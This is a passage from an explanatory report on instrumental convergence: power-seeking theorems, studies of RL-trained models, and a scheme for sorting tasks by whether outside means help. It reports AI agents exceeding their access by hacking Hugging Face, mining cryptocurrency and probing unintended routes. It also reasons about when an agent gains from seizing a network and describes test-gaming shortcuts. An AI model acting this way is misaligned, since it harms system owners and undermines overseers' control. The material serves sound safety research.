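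Until someone answers those questions, accidental reward or imitation seems a more likely explanation than a plan to become rich. ROME's behaviour looks more like Omohundro's predictions than almost anything the Hugging Face agents did, because ROME acquired both computing power and money. But its behaviour is weaker evidence for his argument, because nobody has shown that ROME acquired them to pursue a goal.

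### A model whose score fell

If reinforcement learning generally taught models to seek resources and avoid control, longer training should make these behaviours more common. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training.

The last stage of that training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 written scenarios, covering shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several forms of deception. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to explain how it would handle them, including any steps that people might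 not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

| Stage of training | Scenarios showing the behaviour, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues compare the final version with the one trained only on example answers. Sixteen scenarios changed category between the two, 13 of them for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger model in the same family also improved, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

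The effect of RLVR itself looks even larger, because RLVR began after the preference training, when the count was 29. Most of the early rise had happened by then. The peak at step 200 was only six scenarios higher, a difference that could easily be noise.

The low final rate may partly reflect the 1,024-token limit that Alparslan and colleagues set on each answer. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason at greater length, so later versions may have reached the limit before describing what they would do. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak, though agreement was 88% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues also say that their result isn't evidence that models trained this way are broadly safe.

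This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that probing increased, because the studies measured different things. The OLMo-3 study examined what a model without tools wrote about imagined situations. OpenAI examined what agents did in environments where they could reach services they weren't meant to use. A model can write a cautious answer about hacking and still try an unintended route after hours of failure.

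The training also differed, which could explain both results. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. OpenAI's agents had tools, some of their tasks were broken, and they sometimes earned rewards for getting around the obstacles. If training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, we should expect more probing from OpenAI's agents, but not necessarily from models trained on mathematics and coding problems.

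That is a plausible reconciliation, but nobody has tested it directly. The OLMo-3 study used the same scenarios throughout, whereas OpenAI's rates could have risen partly because the mix of tasks changed or the agents worked for longer. A better test would be to train two copies of an agent, one with broken tasks and one without, and run saved versions of both on the same set of solvable and impossible tasks. If the loop is real, the copy trained with broken tasks should probe more, even on tasks that can be done honestly.

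## What keeps a subgoal limited, and what lets it grow

Almost every task requires some resources or control over the surroundings, but a modest amount is usually enough. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, kept looking for more access long after they could produce the flag for any task.

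A subgoal can stay small because time is short, because effort has a downside for the agent, because each addition helps less than the last, or because expanding it would interfere with the rest of the plan, but any of these limits can fail.

### Time, effort and diminishing returns

Suppose an agent has 100 files to convert at a minute each, and could spend an hour getting access to a machine that works twice as fast. With the new machine the job takes 60 + 50 = 110 minutes instead of 100, so the agent should start converting right away. With 1,000 files, the machine cuts the job from 1,000 minutes to 560. However fast the machine is, an hour of preparation can't save time on a job that would take less than an hour without it.

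A short horizon rules out only slow preparations. An agent that can copy itself onto 50 idle machines in ten seconds has a reason to do so even for a short job. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example of Stuart Russell's in which a system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The horizon can also be longer than it looks. If the agent expects 100 files every day and cares about all of them, then by the second day the hour of preparation has saved at least as much time as it took.

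A penalty on effort can stop a subgoal from growing even when there is plenty of time. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to pursue it, because Gallow values the time it would take more. As with the broomstick's buckets, this works only if the agent's own goal includes the penalty. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would find the downsides of acquiring resources so small that it would acquire them anyway. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call it small without assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right about how much the agent minds an hour of work, but not about how many hours it needs. A more capable agent may get the same password in less time, so a penalty that discouraged one model may not discourage its successor.

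With diminishing returns, each addition helps less than the one before. Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier, and each supplier's quality is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of k suppliers has an expected quality of k/(k + 1). A second supplier raises this from 0.5 to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a similar example from queueing theory. Joining the better of two queues instead of a random one greatly reduces the longest expected delay, but having three or more to choose from adds comparatively little.

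Diminishing returns stop an agent from acquiring more resources only if doing so also has some drawback, because even a small gain is otherwise worth having. Some combinations of resources don't have diminishing returns. At the pottery, for example, buying press and glazing time together kept producing gains. In a contest, each side needs more than its rival, so each side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more.

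### Subgoals that restrain one another

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes how a subgoal can be limited by the plan it belongs to. For example, a baker might care about one chocolate cake and nothing else, and so wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if the kitchen has no cocoa powder, the baker has to get some without melting the oven or breaking the eggs, because the cake still needs both. Getting cocoa therefore comes with restrictions that baking the cake doesn't.

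In a restaurant the restrictions go further. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what the next customers will order, so it makes sense to save ingredients and tools that could be useful. The other chefs also want the restaurant to succeed, so this chef should put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every order. The chef has a reason to leave these free for the others, whereas the usual argument from instrumental convergence is that an agent will grab them.

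Wentworth and Lorell hope that similar restrictions turn up for many different goals. If they do, developers might be able to build an AI that treats even its highest goals as subgoals, and so avoids interfering with whatever most agents need.

A comment under the post connects this idea to prices. A planner that can't check every combination of actions could put an internal price on each robot-hour and each load of iron ore, much like the pottery's shadow prices. The price of every egg broken on the trip for cocoa would then count against the trip. But these prices measure only what matters to the planner's own goal, so a colleague's computer has a price of zero if nothing in the plan depends on it.

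Other comments raise harder objections. The chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and the restrictions that keep a kitchen usable for them do little to protect its cockroaches. Sometimes a larger goal requires one subgoal to override the rest, as when the head chef closes the restaurant for renovation and everyone else has to stop cooking. Strict restrictions might also paralyse an agent that has nobody to ask for an exception. In policing or war, the goal is to disrupt somebody else's plans.

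The reply to the objection about shared goals is that the agent would respect whatever serves a wide variety of goals, including those of other agents. This describes how such an agent would behave but doesn't explain why training would produce one. The cockroach objection seems the strongest. The Hugging Face agents shared tools and notes with each other, much as the chefs would, while breaking into the systems of a company whose own work was not part of their plan.

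### Bounded services and the pull toward agents

A designer can try to limit subgoals by keeping each task small. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that practical work divides naturally into services that are limited in scope, time and resources. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a far more intelligent system could do the same task without taking on a larger one. Drexler writes that pursuing long-term subgoals in such a task "would waste resources", so training for efficiency can suppress off-task planning as well as off-task actions.

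Larger jobs are split among several of these services. One system asks users what they want, another sets up the systems that will provide it, and others supply resources, monitor quality and develop upgrades. Each has to finish its task without undue cost or delay.

None of them has to be ignorant. Yudkowsky warns that a general AI does not think about cars and planes in separate modules that a designer could restrict. Drexler's translation example avoids this difficulty. A good translator may need to know about sport, chemistry and history, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another.

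The claim about waste holds only if training penalises waste. ROME's cryptocurrency mining recurred in different runs even though it took processors away from ROME's own training. Drexler also expects an economy of AI services as a whole to gather resources and improve its technology, even if no single system plans to. Most services would earn those resources by being useful, but Drexler mentions theft and fraud as other ways to get them.

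Branwen argues that people won't keep AI systems so confined. The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool" AIs that work out the options, as Google Maps does, and leave a person to act on them. Much of the argument also applies to Drexler's services. Part of it is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of every trade, even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed of trading.

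The other part is about intelligence. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study, how long to compute, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. For instance, researchers who review a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed trial would need. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to take no action. Like Good's theorem, the proof assumes that the solver uses its options well, so the agent must have learned when acting doesn't help.

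*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan their resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it act. AI companies are already building agents, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to business sense and user demand. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which Drexler writes that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated".

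Agency doesn't by itself make a subgoal open-ended, though Branwen is persuasive about the demand for agents. A system that can pick its own training examples from a fixed collection has more freedom than one that can't, but its options are still limited to that collection. The subgoal becomes open in means when the system can add to the collection, for instance by gathering new data from the internet.

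### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact account of when capable agents keep their options open. Its agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes its total reward. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

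In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. If it shuts down, it stays in a single state forever. In the room on the right, it can stay in either of two states or move between them. If we relabel the states, that room gives the agent every option it has after shutting down, as well as others.

Turner and colleagues proved a general result about such cases. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a relabelled copy of the options after another action, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second.

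Goals are counted by shuffling rewards among the states. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, which can be shutdown or either of two states in the room, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these, so in the other four the best state is in the room. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later raised the guarantee for a small environment from half of the shuffles to three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best option for Pac-Man.

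Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from then on, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state s, V(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and each of the two states in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3. These match the figures for the best of one supplier and the best of two.

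The tendency depends on the agent caring about the future. If γ is 0, only the next state counts. If the rewards are also independent and follow the same distribution, going left and going right are equally likely to be best. The theorems apply to optimal agents in environments with certain symmetries, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to trained agents for later work. They also suggest that such agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad points out that they offer this as a conjecture.

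### From most goals to one task

A narrow task has one goal, so a result about most goals doesn't show what that task requires. If the developer gives shutdown the reward of 3, the agent does best by finishing and switching off, so it will. The four shuffles that favour the room assign the rewards differently, so they don't apply to this agent.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

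Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the agent can settle in any of 97 Dreamland states or three states outside, the best state is in Dreamland in 97% of shuffles. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, Dreamland gives developers an easy substitute for the off switch. If it isn't, the original argument about shutdown is much weaker.

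Counting is more informative when nobody knows an agent's goal, and training may well leave a model with aims that its developers didn't choose. But the relevant average is then over the goals that training tends to produce, which may not necessarily resemble a random shuffle.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Thorstad has many goals that money would help with, but also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Similarly, the fact that power would be useful to an agent doesn't imply that the agent will pursue it. Arguments about catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

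Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia if we knew nothing about its desires. Gallow draws the strength of Sia's desire for each possible outcome at random and independently. In a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so no means is best for every set of desires.

With three or more actions to choose from, Sia is slightly biased toward those that leave less to chance. The value of an action with a certain outcome depends entirely on how much Sia likes that outcome, so it is often the best or worst option. The value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average of how much Sia likes each one, so it tends to fall in the middle. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival, because a disruptive agent may make the future less predictable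 by staying alive.

Gallow also finds biases toward keeping present desires and toward actions that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue instead that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's argument depends heavily on drawing each of an agent's desires independently. Such an agent might love a world with 1,000 correct reports and hate one with 1,001. The goals people give agents are more orderly, and many of them require the same things, such as computing time. The argument is therefore stronger against the idea that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking than against the idea that agents with ordinary jobs will often find the same resources useful.

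### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim about power. If one situation lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it, and may accept some risk to get there. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so which situation is better may depend on the agent's goal.

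Tarsney's example works with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are ten. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| What satisfies the agent | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
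| Any of nine outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

When the cauldron is nearly full, most outcomes satisfy the broomstick's goal, so it mainly needs protection against the few things that could still go wrong. Minsky's machine can succeed only by finding a proof, which is a rare outcome, so it has more use for anything that makes that outcome more likely.

Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at other people's expense. If several friends would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

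The general argument is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents that maximise expected utility to find such power tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. In a world with many strong rivals, where bids for power are risky and prevent the agent from getting other things it values, the argument may predict relatively little.

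Narrow tasks often have a good chance of success by ordinary means, which leaves an agent little reason to risk trying to take control. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of finishing its task that way. Taking control of the company's network would guarantee success, but if the attempt failed, somebody would switch the agent off and the task would fail. An agent that cares only about the task should make the attempt only if it has more than a 99% chance of working. If the ordinary chance of success is 1%, an attempt with a 2% chance is better, and if the task is impossible by ordinary means, an attempt with any chance of working is better. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route led to many more shortcuts, which fits this pattern. Even then, most agents didn't take one, so something besides finishing the task probably affected their choices.

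## Sorting real tasks

Before running an agent, it would help to know which tasks give it a reason to look beyond ordinary means. The tests from operations research, planning and decision theory can sort tasks this way if applied in a sensible order. The tests show what a solver has reason to pursue if it cares only about the stated goal. A solver that also cares about rules or other people may not pursue those things.

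### Five questions

In this report, "the grant" means everything that the person setting the task has allowed: the permitted actions, the information supplied, and any money, time or machines that come with the task.

1. Can the permitted actions reach the goal?
2. Does any limit bind, so that a little more money, time, computing power or access would improve the result?
3. Could the solver still find out anything that would change its plan?
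4. Can the solver check at a fixed cost that it has succeeded?
5. Does success depend on changing something outside the grant, or on keeping it running?

If the permitted actions can't achieve the goal, the solver needs something from outside the grant, or someone has to change the goal. If they can achieve it, but the answer to a later question points to something outside the grant, then outside means are useful. If no later answer does, outside means don't help and the task is closed.

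Feasibility comes first because it can be enough to classify a task. If every plan has to change something outside the grant, the task is infeasible, so the question about surroundings is mainly needed for things that must stay as they are. For example, an agent can run a three-hour test using only permitted actions, but it can't finish the test if somebody restarts the machine after two hours.

A stuck agent often can't be sure that its task is infeasible, so an honest answer may be that it hasn't found a plan that works yet. If an approved blocker report is available, this is a good time to use it.

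### Twelve tasks

The table gives a verdict for each task in its usual wording, along with the question that matters most.

| Task | Means outside the grant | Deciding question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a formal proof in Lean | Idle | Checking | The files contain everything the checker needs, and it accepts or rejects the proof |
| Write a function that passes the supplied tests | Idle, if the tests are consistent | Checking | Running the tests takes seconds and settles whether the work is done |
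| Translate a supplied letter for someone to read | Mostly idle | Information | Only an ambiguous phrase would need a question to the writer |
| Set up a fresh machine to run one experiment | Idle, if the grant includes downloads | Surroundings | The changes may be extensive, but the user has handed over the whole machine |
| Book a train within a budget | Idle, if a listed fare fits | Feasibility | Any suitable ticket will do |
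| Publish a post with a time that the posting tool can't set | Required | Feasibility | No permitted action produces the time |
| Find the cheapest supplier of a part | Useful | Information | The next supplier might be cheaper |
| Make a program run as fast as possible | Useful | Limits | No speed is enough, so more time for experiments keeps helping |
| Prove an open conjecture | Useful | Limits | More computing raises the chance of finding a proof |
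| Repair a live service | Useful, sometimes required | Surroundings | The fault may be in a system that belongs to somebody else |
| Run a shop | Useful | Limits | Extra stock, staff and money can all raise profit, and the work never ends |
| Write a good research paper | Useful | Information | Another experiment could change the conclusion, and no test proves that a paper is good |

A task's size has little to do with whether it is closed or open-ended. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was enormous, but checking it was a closed task once people agreed that the formal statement was the right one. Finding the cheapest supplier of a single screw is a small task, but it has no natural end.

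Some of these verdicts are debatable. A translator who only has to make a letter readable can stop after one careful draft, but one preparing a novel for publication might reasonably want to ask the author, consult several earlier translations and spend another year on it. "Passes the supplied tests" is a closed task, but "works for all our customers" isn't, because customers will do things the tests don't cover.

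Repairing a live service is hard to classify in advance. Suppose an online shop stops taking payments. The agent may read the shop's logs and restart its programs, but the fault could be with the payment company or in a security certificate that only one employee can renew. Until the agent finds the cause, it can't tell whether it needs outside help. The shop is also losing sales every minute, so anything that speeds up the search has value.

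A shop owner can split some closed tasks off from an open one. Running the shop is open and includes deciding whether to sell tea at all, but "Reorder the usual brand of tea when fewer than ten boxes are left" is nearly closed.

A closed task isn't necessarily safe. For example, an agent can pass every test by writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, and it needs nothing from outside the grant to do this. The five questions only cover reasons to go beyond the grant, so they can't be used to identify cheating within it.

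### One train booking

Small changes can move a task from one class to another. Suppose a manager writes, "Book me a train that's due in Leeds by ten on Tuesday, for no more than £80. Use the company's booking site and card." The site lists every train. One is due at 9.10 and costs £72, another at 9.40 costs £95, and a third at 10.25 costs £48.

The task is closed. The agent can reach the goal by booking the 9.10, which leaves £8 of the budget unspent. Another £15 would let it book the 9.40, but this wouldn't improve the result, because the manager asked only for a train due by ten. The site lists every train, so further searching won't find anything that matters. The agent can check the booking by reading the confirmation. The site has to keep working for a few minutes, but the agent has no particular reason to think it won't.

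| Change to the request | What happens | Means outside the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The budget falls to £60 | No listed train is both early enough and cheap enough | Required |
| The card needs approval from finance | The agent can't pay | Required |
| The agent may use any seller | The £72 ticket still meets the request | Idle |
| The manager wants the lowest fare on the company's site | The agent compares the listed fares and books the 9.10 | Idle |
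| The manager wants the lowest fare from any seller | Another seller might be cheaper | Useful |
| The manager wants to be certain of arriving by ten | The train might be late | Useful |
| The manager wants at least a 95% chance of arriving by ten | The 9.10 is reliable enough | Idle |

With a budget of £60, no listed fare meets both the price limit and the arrival time. The manager could fix this by adding £12 or by accepting a train that arrives at 10:25. The agent could try to fix it on its own by looking for a suitable fare from another seller, but the manager has told it to use the company's site.

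The search loses its clear end only when the manager both asks for the lowest fare and lets the agent use any seller. If the manager only asks for the lowest fare, the agent can compare every fare on a complete list, and if the only change is to allow any seller, it already has a ticket that will do. Someone who wants a closed task can therefore ask for the best result as long as the list of options is short and complete.

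The request for certainty means that the task ends when the manager reaches Leeds, rather than when the train is booked. Suppose the 9.10 arrives after ten on 4% of Tuesdays. The agent then has a reason to look for news of strikes, book an earlier train or reserve a hotel for the night before, though none of these brings the risk to zero. If the manager asks for a 95% chance instead, the agent can book the 9.10 and stop, because that train arrives by ten on 96% of Tuesdays.

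Repeating a task can also change its class. Suppose a discount card costs £30 and cuts the £72 fare to £48. For a single journey with a £60 limit, the card doesn't help, because the total is £78. If the manager travels every week and the limit is an average of £60 per journey, the card brings the cost within the limit from the third journey, when the total is £174 and the limit is £180. Acquiring a lasting resource now makes sense, but the manager may never have considered whether "book a train" includes permission to buy a card.

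### Messiness in benchmarks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) tried to measure how their benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate.

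METR also scored 104 of the tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 factors present. Two contractors and a researcher did the labelling. Most of the factors fit under one of the five questions, although METR doesn't group them that way.

| Question | Related messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | None |
| Limits | The task depends on a limited resource that the agent can't easily replace |
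| Information | The agent must seek information; it can't easily tell which effects it caused; the scoring rules leave out something that matters |
| Checking | The task provides no way to check an answer; scoring isn't fully automatic; a useful result has to meet unstated requirements |
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; the agent must coordinate in real time, modify itself or its tools, or improve itself |
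| None of the five | The task comes from real life; it is unusual; the agent can't easily reset it; irreversible mistakes are likely; an opponent exploits weaknesses |

No factor covers feasibility because people had completed every task at least once. The factors in the last row, such as irreversible mistakes, can make a task hard without making it open.

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details, which would make it messier than any task they tested.

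Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Among the tasks from HCAST, the larger of the two collections that METR scored, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. But the researchers chose messiness factors they expected to trouble current models, so the relationship may be weaker for models from other periods. It would also be unwise to extrapolate the trend to writing a research paper, because nobody measured tasks in that range.

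Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy group.

A small experiment shows why a total score can mislead. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. The original instruction referred to "the AR report", while a messier version didn't name the document and replaced the file names with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes on the messier version instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded more often, in 50% of runs instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", didn't find them because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

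Whether a task is closed also depends on what the solver already knows. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real jobs from METR's own software, and the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its maintainers. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three models that are now old failed it in every one of about 30 runs. The contractor had the same instruction as the maintainer but had to look for information the maintainer already had.

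In January 2026, after time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, one of the paper's main authors published a note at METR about the limits of the work. The author points out that the tasks are self-contained and involve no continuing exchange with a person, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration. The author also warns that AI companies can train on anything a program can grade. Results on gradable tasks therefore tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere, unless the benchmark's designers make the tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

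A separate re-analysis in 2026 looked for what makes some of METR's tasks unusually hard for newer models. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its score. Almost none of these properties clearly predicted which tasks were harder than expected for their length. One likely reason is that the tasks are too similar. If nearly all of them have an automatic score and a static environment, comparing them reveals little about tasks that have neither.

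A good result on such a benchmark is therefore much better evidence about closed tasks than about open ones. It suggests that an agent could write a function that passes supplied tests, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent could run a shop. Researchers can also learn little from it about what the agent would do to get more stock or money, because few of the tasks make resources scarce. To find out, they would need tasks in which the agent could obtain more of something, ask people questions and affect systems that others use. They would also have to record both what the agent did along the way and whether it finished.

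### Boundaries that people draw

All five questions depend on a list of actions, facts and limits, and someone has to decide what goes on it. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of simplified description a small world. In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, the three actions give only six outcomes to compare.

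The cook has many other options, such as smelling the egg, asking when it was bought or making pancakes instead. Leaving these out is harmless if none of them would change the best choice, but nobody can be sure of that without looking outside the small world. Savage knew of no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it was a matter of judgement and experience.

Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher, came to think that his profession paid too little attention to this step. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) criticised the effect of academic research on the field's practice. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, he describes managers as facing "messes", systems of changing problems that affect each other. Analysts extract separate problems from these messes. The price of press time at the pottery came from solving one such extracted problem.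 It was correct for the hours and earnings in the model, but the model left out the possibility that the glazer would resign if the owner kept adding work.

*Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, which quotes Ackoff's paper, asks why analysts keep putting optimising models into large organisations when they know that events outside the models will disturb the results. People do something similar when they describe a small world to an AI agent and then connect the agent to a larger one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) names unstated limits on internet use as one possible cause of unsanctioned actions by agents that year.

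Sometimes it is right to redraw a task's boundary. In the summer of 1951, the research organisation RAND began a study to answer questions from the US Air Staff. By the usual account, the Air Force wanted advice on how to acquire, build and maintain bomber bases overseas. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered how far each base was from its targets and supplies, and also how far it was from places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. They then estimated how many bombers the United States would lose on the ground.

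That addition can reverse the answer. Suppose an overseas base cuts the cost of each bomber by a third, but a surprise attack would destroy half the bombers there and none of those at home. Each surviving bomber would then cost a third more overseas than at home. According to histories of the study, the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

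In effect, the team changed the goal from cheap bases to bombers that could survive an attack. They widened the question without exceeding their authority, because they wrote up their conclusions and briefed the Air Force, which decided what to do. An agent can do the same when it thinks its task leaves out something important.

### The mirrors beside the lifts

A more famous story about redefining a problem concerns slow lifts. Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…*, quotes the version in Ackoff's 1999 book *Re-creating the Corporation*. Tenants of a large office building complained about the wait. Engineers considered adding lifts, installing faster ones and using computer controls, but found no satisfactory solution. A young psychologist in the building's personnel department thought the tenants were bored and suggested putting mirrors in the lobbies. The complaints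 stopped, and some tenants congratulated the management on the improved service.

The origin of the story is uncertain. Lecture slides from 2007 on MIT OpenCourseWare set it in New York in 1955 and credit a consultant who was a friend of Ackoff's. In 99% Invisible's *Queue Theory and Design*, the queueing expert Richard Larson says that Ackoff sent a research aide to New York, who tried the mirrors in one building for a month. INFORMS's *Russ Ackoff's Parable* (2010), a column written as a conversation between analysts, says that nobody knows who had the idea, though some think it was one of Ackoff's students. Another version takes place at a hotel group. None of these accounts names the building or gives the number of complaints, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence that mirrors work.

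The engineers and the psychologist were working on different tasks. The engineers tried to shorten the wait and found no acceptable plan, while the psychologist tried to stop the complaints and needed only a few mirrors. Stopping the complaints is a good substitute for shortening the wait if boredom was the real problem. If tenants were missing appointments, the mirrors might have hidden the problem.

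An agent told to reduce complaints could also remove the complaints form. Like the mirrors, this would reduce the number of recorded complaints without making the lifts any faster. But the mirrors at least made the wait more pleasant, whereas removing the form would only stop the owner from hearing complaints. The owner could also judge the mirrors before agreeing to them, because in Larson's version the aide had to get the money for them first.
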